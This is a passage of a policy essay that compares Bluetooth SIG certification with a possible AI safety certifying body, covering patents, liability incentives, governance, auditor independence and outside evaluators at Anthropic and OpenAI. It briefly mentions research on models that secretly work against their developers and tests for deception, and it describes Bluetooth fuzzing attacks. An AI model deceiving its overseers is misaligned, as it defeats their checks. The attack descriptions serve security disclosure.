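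They have even less on safety. For PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), analysts at a patent advisory firm read all 69 of OpenAI's patent families, which are groups of filings on the same invention. They found none on how to design a model, train it or make it behave as intended. A few cover safety features of products:

- a filter that detects hateful, sexual or violent text;
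- a tool that removes personal information;
- an automated reviewer for assistants that users build;
- a check that can block a dangerous action before an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) takes it on someone's computer.

OpenAI may have filed other patent applications that are not yet public, because applications stay secret for about 18 months. Google and Microsoft each filed more than 20 times as many applications as OpenAI in 2025, and some of those may cover safety methods.

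Still, competitors can usually avoid a patent on a safety method. OpenAI's filter patent describes one procedure for training a filter, and a competitor can train one differently. Even Google's patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, leaves room to work around it. Rapacke Law Group's *What Founders Must Know Before the Most Valuable AI Patents Lock Them* explains that the patent requires a specific arrangement of an encoder and a decoder. A model that uses only attention, the transformer's central mechanism, does not automatically infringe.

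Some patent claims are necessary to Bluetooth because its specification prescribes exactly how devices exchange signals. A safety standard would more likely prescribe a result, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, and leave the method to the developer. The certifying body could make a patent necessary by writing its members' preferred method into the standard. That would be a poor reason to choose a method, and the standard would then exclude better methods that researchers found later.

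Even a patent on a safety method with no substitute would give developers little reason to join, because they could still sell their models without the method. A manufacturer, by contrast, has no Bluetooth product to sell if it cannot use the Bluetooth patents.

A model also doesn't usually need to connect to rival models. A chatbot can answer questions, write code or summarise a contract whether or not any other company's chatbot has a certificate. Agents are a partial exception because they have to connect to other companies' tools.

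### OpenAI's patent pledge

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that the company's patents, if it ever had any, "will be shared with the world", according to Mondaq's *Content generating AI*. The company's current promise, in *Our approach to patents* (2025), is narrower. It pledges to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

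That last condition could cover almost anything, including ordinary competition. MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), written by patent lawyers, argues that the exceptions make the promise much weaker than it appears. Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, compares the pledge with Tesla's 2014 offer of its patents and suspects that OpenAI's pledge may be mostly public relations. A journal article, *OpenAI's patent pledge*, finds the pledge's scope and duration too uncertain for other companies to rely on it easily. OpenAI has also paid for unusually fast decisions on its patent applications, and IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) takes this as a sign that OpenAI may want to enforce its patents or bargain with them.

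The Bluetooth licence is much easier to rely on than OpenAI's patent pledge. It sets out which patent claims it covers and what a product must do to benefit, and members cannot revoke it. An AI certifying body could ask its members for a similar promise not to assert their patents against certified systems. OpenAI would give up little by agreeing if it meant its pledge. But the promise would attract other developers only if they already feared a patent lawsuit.

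### The cost of withholding a safety method

A licence limited to certified systems would also keep safety methods from the developers that most need them. OpenAI published but didn't patent its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. PatentVest notes that the whole industry now uses the method. If OpenAI had patented it and licensed it only to certified developers, a small laboratory that couldn't afford the tests would have had to infringe the patent, find another method, or release a model that behaved worse.

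Patents do have an advantage over trade secrets, because a patent owner has to publish how the invention works, while a company can keep a trade secret for as long as nobody discovers it. Developers keep some of their training methods secret, and a patent pool that gave them access to one another's work might persuade them to disclose more. Free publication, however, spreads a method faster than a shared patent does.

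A certifying body would do better to let everyone use its members' safety methods and reserve patents on product features for certified systems. OpenAI, for example, has patents on letting an assistant edit documents and on reusing repeated text to cut costs. Withholding these features from uncertified systems would not make anyone less safe. But competitors can often build such features another way, and most of OpenAI's filings are American, so the patents would have less effect abroad. Access to them would be a small extra benefit of membership, and few developers would submit to demanding tests just to get it.

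### Other reasons to join

Four other benefits could replace the patent licence. Each depends on someone outside the certifying body being willing to treat certified systems differently.

| Benefit | Who could withhold it | What happens to a developer that declines to join |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from lawsuits | Legislators and courts, which decide what a certificate is worth | It faces the same liability as before |
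| Government contracts | The agency that is buying | It loses that agency's business |
| Insurance | Each insurer | It pays more or goes without cover |
| Access for AI agents | The companies that run the tools and websites | Its agents lose access, if most of those companies insist on a certificate |

### Protection from lawsuits: California's SB 813

California legislators considered offering legal protection as a reward for certification. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, and his office described a voluntary arrangement in which developers that met the standards of independent panels would become eligible for legal protections.

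The protection was at first very broad. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), anyone sued over an injury or property damage would have had a complete defence if a panel had certified the AI system at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence covered companies that deployed the system as well as its developer.

The committee's analysis gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software into its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Deployers would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since dangers they didn't know about couldn't be used to show intent. The panels would have competed for clients and might have lowered their standards to attract them. Fathom,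 which sponsored the bill, hoped to run one of the panels.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, which would have protected only developers. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but an injured person could have offered evidence to the contrary. Legislators dropped the presumption too when they rebuilt the bill around a state commission, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By January 2026 the trade association TechNet was objecting that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

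Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a verifier, and a company is not liable merely because it fails to meet a standard. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This provision may add little, since the Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good safety standards.

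The bill's history shows how hard it is to set the right level of protection. A complete defence would attract developers, but it would remove much of their reason to be careful after certification and leave injured people to bear their losses if the tests missed something. The rebuttable presumption was a better compromise because a careless developer could still lose in court. It would appeal mainly to developers that expect lawsuits, including the large American companies whose systems most people use.

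### Government contracts and insurance

A government can favour certified systems without changing anyone's right to sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis suggested that the trust of government buyers might be enough reward by itself. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California already requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. The state could also require a certificate.

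The pressure would also reach developers that don't sell to the state themselves. Many of the state's suppliers are deployers, so a contract could require them to build on a certified model, and they would then press the model's developer to get it certified. A developer with no interest in government work, direct or indirect, could ignore this pressure.

Governments may also dislike the delay. A 2024 California bill, SB 892, would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had written a purchasing standard for them. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he expected it to delay technology projects and raise their cost. Governments would find a purchasing rule easier to accept if it favoured certified systems at first and required them only once several were on the market.

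Insurers could charge more for an uncertified system or refuse to cover it, and insurance-linked standards such as AIUC-1 are already based on this idea. This would affect small deployers most, because one large claim could ruin them and their customers may insist that they have cover. A large developer might be able to pay its own losses. If a certificate gave complete protection from lawsuits, as the first version of SB 813 would have, certified companies would have much less need for liability insurance.

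### Access for AI agents

The closest AI counterpart to a Bluetooth connection is the link between an agent and the tools it uses. An agent that books travel must exchange messages with airlines, calendars and payment services, and it is of little use if those services reject its requests. Open protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol define a common format for these messages. A certifying body could own a conformance mark for one of these protocols and grant it only to agents that had also passed safety tests. The companies that run the tools would then accept only agents with the mark.

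Patents might matter more here, because a protocol prescribes exact messages and developers could be unable to avoid some patent claims on them. Companies are filing many patent applications on agents. In the United States, Nvidia leads with 128, followed by Microsoft with 112 and Google with 91, according to Digital Science's *IFI CLAIMS*. But a company that has released a protocol for anyone to use would find it hard to make a safety test a condition of use later, because developers could keep using the old version or adopt a rival protocol without one.

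Agents can also use a service without going through its official connection. OpenAI's patents describe an agent that takes screenshots of ordinary programs and then clicks and types as a person would. A shop that refused uncertified agents at its official connection could therefore still receive their orders through its public website. Banks and payment companies would have a better chance of enforcing the rule, because they already check who is using an account and can refuse a transaction.

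### When the law makes testing compulsory

None of these benefits would bring in a developer that sells to consumers, can pay its own losses and doesn't need official connections, but a law could. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year. The rule applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The auditors check whether a developer complied with the law, including its duty to publish and follow its own safety framework. A draft federal bill released in June 2026 would require large developers to have a licensed verifier assess them twice a year.

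A certifying body could still have a role under such laws, for instance if the state accepted its tests as evidence of compliance. Developers would then need approval from it or a competing body to obey the law. This would give them a stronger reason to join than Bluetooth's patents give manufacturers, but the reason would come from the state rather than from anything the members owned.

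## Members who pay for the tests, write them and must pass them

A certifying body built like the SIG would put AI developers in charge of the tests their own systems had to pass. The fourth premise is that they would not skew those tests in their own favour. In Bluetooth, manufacturers' control does little harm, because a bad product soon hurts the company that made it. An unsafe AI system may not hurt its developer. Experience with website seals and pollution audits also suggests that certifiers who depend on the companies they check often pass companies that should fail.

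### Who runs the SIG

In its bylaws, Bluetooth SIG (2024) divides its members into three classes:

- Promoter Members are the only ones that vote on the SIG's affairs. There can be no more than eight unless all of them agree to admit another. Each appoints one director, who must be its employee, agent or consultant.
- Associate Members pay dues and can join the groups that write specifications and tests. Up to four of them can have a nominee on the board, but only if every Promoter's director approves.
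- Adopter Members have no vote, though the board may let them join some groups. The free basic membership belongs to this class.

The SIG has more than 40,000 members, and a few of them decide who sits on its board. Bluetooth SIG's *Board of directors* lists ten directors, who work for Apple, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Motorola Mobility, Nokia, Qualcomm, Telink Semiconductor and Toshiba. All of the five founding companies except IBM still have a seat.

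A committee called the Bluetooth Qualification Review Board sets the requirements for showing that a product complies, and proposes changes to the Qualification Program Reference Document. Each Promoter can appoint a delegate to it, while an Associate's delegate needs the approval of four-fifths of the directors. The directors can overrule the committee by a simple majority, but they need four-fifths to change the Reference Document or adopt a specification. On a board of ten that means eight votes, so any three companies can block a rule change.

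Intel and Qualcomm each have an employee on the board, and both own laboratories that test their own products. Those employees therefore help approve the rules that the laboratories apply to their companies' chips.

The Promoters also control discipline. The SIG can suspend or expel a member only if every Promoter's director agrees that it has seriously broken the rules or harmed the SIG's purposes. If the member is itself a Promoter, its own director has no say, but any one of the others can block the decision. Suppose six AI developers ran a certifying body under this rule, and one of them hid a failed test. Any one of the other five could prevent its suspension, either to protect an ally or because it was worried about its own failed tests.

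### What members pay

The charges that the Bluetooth SIG introduced in March 2026 favour companies that qualify many products. The last column shows how many qualification fees a member must pay in a year before the discount covers its dues.

| Membership | Annual dues | Qualification fee | Fees before the discount covers the dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | $0 | $12,000 | No dues to recover |
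| Contributing Adopter, small | $3,500 | $8,000 for the first each year, then $12,000 | One |
| Contributing Adopter, large | $16,500 | $8,000 for the first each year, then $12,000 | Never |
| Associate, small | $11,250 | $6,000 | Two |
| Associate, large | $52,500 | $6,000 | Nine |

An Associate saves $6,000 on each qualification fee. A small Associate saves $12,000 with two qualifications in a year, slightly more than its dues, while a large one needs nine, saving $54,000, to recover its dues. The SIG charges a member only once per Design, so those nine must be for different Designs, and nine models of earbuds built on the same chip would not be enough. A large company that qualifies fewer Designs is presumably paying for its place in the working groups.

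Small firms complain about the flat fee. The start-up in the forum thread by Nicholas had revenue below $1 million a year and was building sensors around a radio module that its supplier had already qualified, but it still owed the full fee, then $11,040. Another user replied that the SIG is "definitely not friendly to startups", since a corporation selling millions of units pays the same amount. The same user said that a discount scheme for new companies had ended in 2020. At today's price, the fee works out to $12 per device for a firm that sells 1,000 devices and about a tenth of a cent for one that sells ten million.

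Most of the companies that approve these charges would hardly notice them. This may not be deliberate, but Adopters cannot vote to change the fee. A small AI developer would be in the same position if the largest developers set the price of certification.

### Why members' control does little harm in Bluetooth

Customers soon return faulty headphones, so the makers gain little from an easy test. If the SIG's directors let a poor radio chip pass, Apple and Google might lose money too, because some buyers would blame the phone when calls dropped. Most members therefore want the test to catch faulty products. Members' control can still lead to high fees or a specification that suits one company's technology, but members can't hide for long that a product doesn't connect.

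This protection weakens when failures are rare. If a model gave dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, almost every customer would be satisfied with the model. At 100 million conversations a day, about 100 people would get such advice daily, and few of them could tell that others had too.

Delay has a similar effect. A coding assistant might write code with a security flaw that an attacker finds two years later, after the developer has replaced the model and the certificate has expired.

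The protection disappears when the people harmed are not the buyers. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the model has done what the criminal wanted, and the harm falls on the patients. Buyers have no reason to return the product, and some will prefer a model that refuses less. Rival developers could test for the weakness, but their own models may have it too, and a scandal would make the shared label less valuable to all of them.

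Developers do have one strong reason to want hard tests. A disaster involving one certified model could lead to strict laws for the whole industry, so careful companies would want to restrain careless ones. But a company in a close race may still prefer an easier test now to a lower chance of regulation later.

### What happens when one member leaves

A large Associate that qualified ten Designs in a year would pay the SIG $112,500. If it quit over a test, the SIG could replace that money with the fees from ten Adopters that each qualified one new Design.

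Only a few companies train frontier AI systems, so a certifying body would depend far more on each of them than the Bluetooth SIG does on most of its members. Suppose six developers shared a budget of $60 million equally. If one left, the other five would each have to pay 20% more. If fees followed revenue instead, the largest developer might pay 40% of the budget, and its departure would raise the others' bills by two-thirds. The label would also be missing from the system that most people used. Because every member would know these figures, the largest developer would have leverage even if it stayed.

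Fees from deployers would make the body less dependent on any one company. If 2,000 deployers each paid $12,000 to register a product, they would bring in $24 million, as much as the largest developer pays in this example. The body would still depend on the industry, because deployers want the models they build on to keep the label.

The body could also ask developers to pay several years' dues in advance. The SIG gives no refund to a member that leaves. Under the same rule, a developer that left after failing a test would lose what it had paid.

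### TRUSTe and the websites that bought its seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, which displayed them to reassure visitors. Well-known companies set it up because they preferred private certification to the regulation that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was threatening. Its history is a warning for AI developers that hope a safety label will keep governments from regulating them.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal identified trustworthy sites. For about half a million of the most visited websites, he compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

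A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, untrustworthy sites were more likely to have it, so seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's trust. Of the sites that SiteAdvisor rated trustworthy, 874 out of 516,183 (0.17%) had the seal, compared with 50 out of 13,198 (0.38%) of the untrustworthy ones. Among certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified ones.

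The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 61 sites on its list in July 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on the list in January 2006 were. Edelman had no earlier ratings, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did later.

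Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it did not require a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it received after January 2003.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something before certification. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor penalised practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending a great deal of email. These points weaken the charge that TRUSTe broke its own rules. They don't help a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of honesty, and people would probably take a safety label on an AI system the same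 way.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine's, did better. SiteAdvisor rated three of its 287 certified sites untrustworthy, about 1%. With so few sites, the difference from uncertified ones could be chance, but there was no sign that the seal attracted more than its share of untrustworthy sites. Both organisations charged the websites, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so payment alone doesn't explain why BBBOnLine did better. BBBOnLine examined its applicants in more detail. It also had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. An AI certifier that tests thoroughly may face the same problem, especially if a quicker competitor sells another label.

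The FTC later brought its own case against TRUSTe. In its 2014 complaint, the FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 the company skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised, and that it let customers keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved by five votes to none, barred such misrepresentations and required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed recheck. The case gives a certifying body another legal reason to do the checks it advertises, besides the risk of losing its mark, but the FTC acted only after years of missed rechecks.

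### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

TRUSTe's record can't show what would have happened if someone else had paid, but a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence. The state requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as a Bluetooth member chooses and pays an open laboratory.

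Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000, which was less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
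3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

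The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Presumably the factories expected the regulator to see accurate figures and act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory can still bribe better-paid auditors if nobody checks their work, and auditors whose work is checked still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories choose whom to hire.

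The old system already had rules against dishonesty. An auditor could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. These rules look strict, but they evidently failed. An AI certifying body shouldn't expect a code of conduct to prevent much dishonesty while developers still choose their own testers.

The body could copy the Gujarat arrangement by collecting fees into a common fund, choosing a laboratory at random for each system, and having another laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. Finding enough laboratories would be harder than in Gujarat, where the trial began with 42 audit firms, because few organisations can test a frontier AI system well. Keeping the fund independent would also be harder. Neither the factories nor the auditors controlled the Gujarat fund, but if developers elected the people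 who ran this one, a laboratory might still expect more work after lenient reports.

### What antitrust law would stop

American antitrust law limits what competitors may do together, including when they write a standard. Two Supreme Court decisions show how companies have misused the power to set standards.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel had begun selling a version with a time delay. An executive of the leading seller, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the society's committee on the subject. He and the chairman arranged for someone to send the society a question, and the reply suggested that such a delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to put customers off Hydrolevel's device. The Court held the society liable even though it had not approved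 the scheme, because the volunteers appeared to speak for it.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an electrical code that many states and cities copied into law. A proposal would have let builders run wiring through plastic pipe as well as steel. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association behind the code and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. The companies argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court refused them that protection because they had used votes in a private association to shut out a competitor.

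An AI certifying body could be liable in the same way if a developer's engineer used a committee post to have a rival's model declared unsafe. It could reduce this risk by publishing the evidence for each decision and keeping committee members out of cases about their competitors. Only the Promoters vote in the SIG, so nobody could pack a meeting as the steel companies did, but this leaves the power with a few members. The SIG's bylaws also bar it from getting involved in members' competitive business decisions and allow it to suspend a member that breaks its antitrust rules.

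These decisions protect companies that a standard unfairly excludes, but they offer much less protection against a standard that is too easy. If every developer passes a weak test, no competitor has lost a sale, so none has a reason to sue. Someone later injured by a certified model would probably have to rely on other law.

Antitrust law might even discourage stricter tests. Developers that agreed to delay any model that failed a demanding test would together be restricting what they sell, and their lawyers might advise against such an agreement unless a statute allowed it.

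### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two frontier developers have recently let outsiders work inside their offices on published terms. These arrangements show what developers will currently accept, though they aren't certification.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, would have "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it for money. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

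*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms in more detail. METR's team uses company laptops and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR is allowed to tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

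OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

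Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a few models and some of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact any non-public information. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

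| Source of pressure on the evaluator | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | None; OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed beforehand | Any non-public information |
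| Publication | No veto | No veto, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The terms differ even among OpenAI's four evaluators. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Further conditions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), prevent OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. They also prevent Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

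Working without pay removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which TRUSTe had. The publication rules greatly reduce another, since neither company can simply suppress an unfavourable report. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's account of its own risks in October, for example. But at OpenAI, the ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap in public reporting, because a developer's newest and most capable systems may be used internally for months before anyone outside sees them.

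Both companies still choose their evaluators, which is what gave auditors in Gujarat a financial reason to be lenient. Transluce expects a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but the details aren't settled. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to write a report that would keep it from being invited back, since it can't do its research without access. Assigning evaluators at random would remove that worry, but neither company has offered to do so.

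*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raised broader objections a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but unlike those banks, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

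A certifying body could fix part of this through its membership agreement. Each developer would agree in advance to admit whichever evaluator the body sent, on terms like METR's at Anthropic, and would lose the label if it refused. Directors from outside the industry would need to hold the deciding votes on assignments and fees, or developers could use the board to regain the control they had given up in the agreement. The body would have few evaluators to choose from at first, since METR already works with both companies. But the repeat tests could begin at once, because they need only one other organisation able to run them.

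## The difference between meeting a specification and being safe

Even a laboratory with no reason to favour the developer needs a standard to test against, and the fifth premise is that somebody can write one for AI. The Bluetooth SIG has a detailed specification, yet researchers have repeatedly frozen and crashed products built on qualified chips. An AI certifying body would be in a worse position, because nobody has written a comparable specification of safe behaviour.

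### A lock that conforms but isn't secure or safe

A phone-operated door lock, for example, conforms if its radio and software do what the Bluetooth specification requires. It is interoperable if it works with phones from different makers, and secure if people can't open it without permission. It is safe if it doesn't injure anyone or leave them in danger, whether or not anybody attacks it.

A smart lock can meet the Bluetooth specifications and work with other devices without being secure. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Security and Privacy Best Practices Guide* (2023), the specifications set minimum requirements so that devices can always work together to some extent, but a maker can easily choose security features that are too weak, or leave them out. In Bluetooth Low Energy, the version for battery-powered devices, the maker usually decides whether a phone must prove its identity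 before it can change a setting. If a lock's maker doesn't require this, a stranger nearby can send the unlock command and open the lock, even though it meets the specifications.

Even if the maker closes that gap, the lock may still jam and trap a family during a fire, and no radio test would reveal that defect.

The SIG deliberately lets manufacturers choose which security features to use. Martin Woolley, who works for the SIG, argued in SC Magazine that a factory monitoring system needs very different security from a wireless mouse. This policy is reasonable for a radio standard with so many uses, but it means buyers can't tell from the Bluetooth logo how secure a particular product is.

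### What a conformance verdict needs

To reach a verdict, a tester needs a written requirement, a defined input, an expected output and a rule for deciding whether the actual output passes. For example, the Bluetooth specification requires a low-energy device to answer a request for its version number only once per connection. The tester sends the request twice and expects one answer. A device that answers twice fails, and any competent laboratory should reach the same verdict.

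Certification can miss violations of even a requirement as clear as this. Garbelini, Wang and colleagues found in *SweynTooth* that a Telink Semiconductor chip answered the request repeatedly, although it had passed Bluetooth certification.

### SweynTooth: 17 flaws in certified software

In 2020, researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design and their partners disclosed SweynTooth, a group of flaws in Bluetooth Low Energy software.

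Garbelini and colleagues reasoned that manufacturers and certifiers had already tested how devices respond to correct messages, so sending more of them would reveal little. They wrote a program that imitated the phone, and they modified a small radio dongle to send messages that ordinary Bluetooth equipment will not send.

The program contained a model of the steps in a connection, from finding the device to exchanging encrypted data. At each step it altered parts of a message, sent a correct message at the wrong moment, or did both. It then compared the reply with those the specification allows at that step, and treated a long silence as a possible crash. When an alteration produced a wrong reply, the program tried that kind of alteration more often. This technique, called fuzzing, didn't require the chip makers' source code, and on most chips the first fault appeared within ten minutes.

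In February 2020, ASSET Research Group (2020), a university team, disclosed 12 flaws in software from seven chip makers: Texas Instruments, NXP, Cypress, Dialog Semiconductor, Microchip, STMicroelectronics and Telink. In July it disclosed five more, which also affected Espressif, ON Semiconductor and the open-source Zephyr project.

One of the simplest flaws affected chips from Cypress and NXP. If an attacker within radio range sent a packet with one field set to zero, the chip entered a faulty state and could no longer handle connections properly. The software did not register a crash, so the timer that many products use to restart after one might not help.

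The researchers attacked five commercial products. A Fitbit froze and restarted, and a smart plug switched off the light attached to it. A tracking tag stopped working until somebody opened it and reconnected the battery.

The team estimated how many products had the flaws by searching the SIG's public database for the affected chips' qualification numbers, which returned about 480 listings. A listing can cover several products, but not every product with an affected chip is vulnerable. Some listings were for blood glucose meters and equipment related to pacemakers, which the team did not attack. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) Devices* (2020) also warned that such medical devices use the vulnerable software.

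The flaws spread so widely because brands can reuse a chip maker's qualified Design, which makes Bluetooth qualification cheap but also passes on the chip's faults. A brand then has to wait for the chip maker's fix and find a way to install it in products that customers already own. Deployers that built on a certified AI model would depend on its developer in the same way.

### Broken rules and missing rules

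Better tests would have caught some of the faults easily. Every device the team tested accepted a connection request with a value below 5 in a field that should be between 5 and 16. Telink's software accepted a maximum encryption key size of up to 255 bytes, although the specification's limit is 16. A tester could find either fault by sending one number outside the permitted range.

According to Sudipta Chattopadhyay, who oversaw the research, engineers at some of the chip makers at first objected that the team was sending values outside the specification. The objection makes sense if a test is meant to show that two devices can connect when both follow the specification. But testing only with values the specification allows doesn't protect the owner of a lock, because a burglar has no reason to follow the specification.

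More tests of the existing rules might not have caught the most serious flaws. Two devices normally pair by agreeing on a secret key, which they then use to encrypt their messages. The specification didn't define what a device should do if the other requested encryption before pairing had finished, and the team found that chips from different makers behaved very differently.

Telink's chip began encrypting before a key had been set, so it used a key of all zeros. An attacker who guessed this could complete the connection without pairing. The flaw affected only products that allowed the newer and normally more secure way of pairing, so products that used only the old, insecure method were better protected against this attack.

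A chip from Texas Instruments let an attacker skip a security check near the end of pairing. Garbelini and colleagues trace this flaw and Telink's to situations the specification didn't handle properly.

It isn't always clear whether a flaw breaks a rule or reveals that one is missing. ASSET Research Group argues that every flaw it found also violated a general section of the specification on how to respond to malformed messages. But that section was less than a page long and gave only a few directions and examples. A laboratory can't tell from such a general requirement how a device should reply to a particular malformed message. The team urged the SIG to expand the section and to add basic security tests to certification.

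### BrakTooth, and what the SIG changed

In August 2021 much the same team published similar findings about Bluetooth Classic, the older version that laptops, headphones and speakers use. *BRAKTOOTH* (Garbelini, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) reported 16 flaws after testing 13 devices from 11 vendors, including Intel and Qualcomm. *BrakTooth* (Garbelini, Bedi and colleagues, 2022) raised the number to 18.

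An attacker needed only a computer, a cheap circuit board and the target's Bluetooth address, and didn't have to pair with the device. Most of the flaws let the attacker crash a device or block its connections. One pair of headphones shut down, even while music was playing. The worst flaw, in a popular Espressif chip, let the attacker run functions already stored on the chip, including one that erased its saved data.

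The team found more than 1,400 affected listings in the SIG's database, including listings for Microsoft laptops, entertainment systems in Volvo trucks and equipment for aircraft cabins. It considered this a minimum because the search missed products whose makers had combined an affected chip's Design with others.

Some of these products will probably never be safe from the attacks. One Qualcomm chip had no room left for a fix. Qualcomm didn't plan to fix an old version of another chip, although manufacturers were still listing new products with it in 2021. Texas Instruments reproduced the flaw in its chip but said it would consider a fix only if customers asked for one. After the researchers released their attack tool that November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *BrakTooth Proof of Concept Tool Demonstrates Bluetooth Vulnerabilities* (2021) urged manufacturers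 to update their products or find workarounds.

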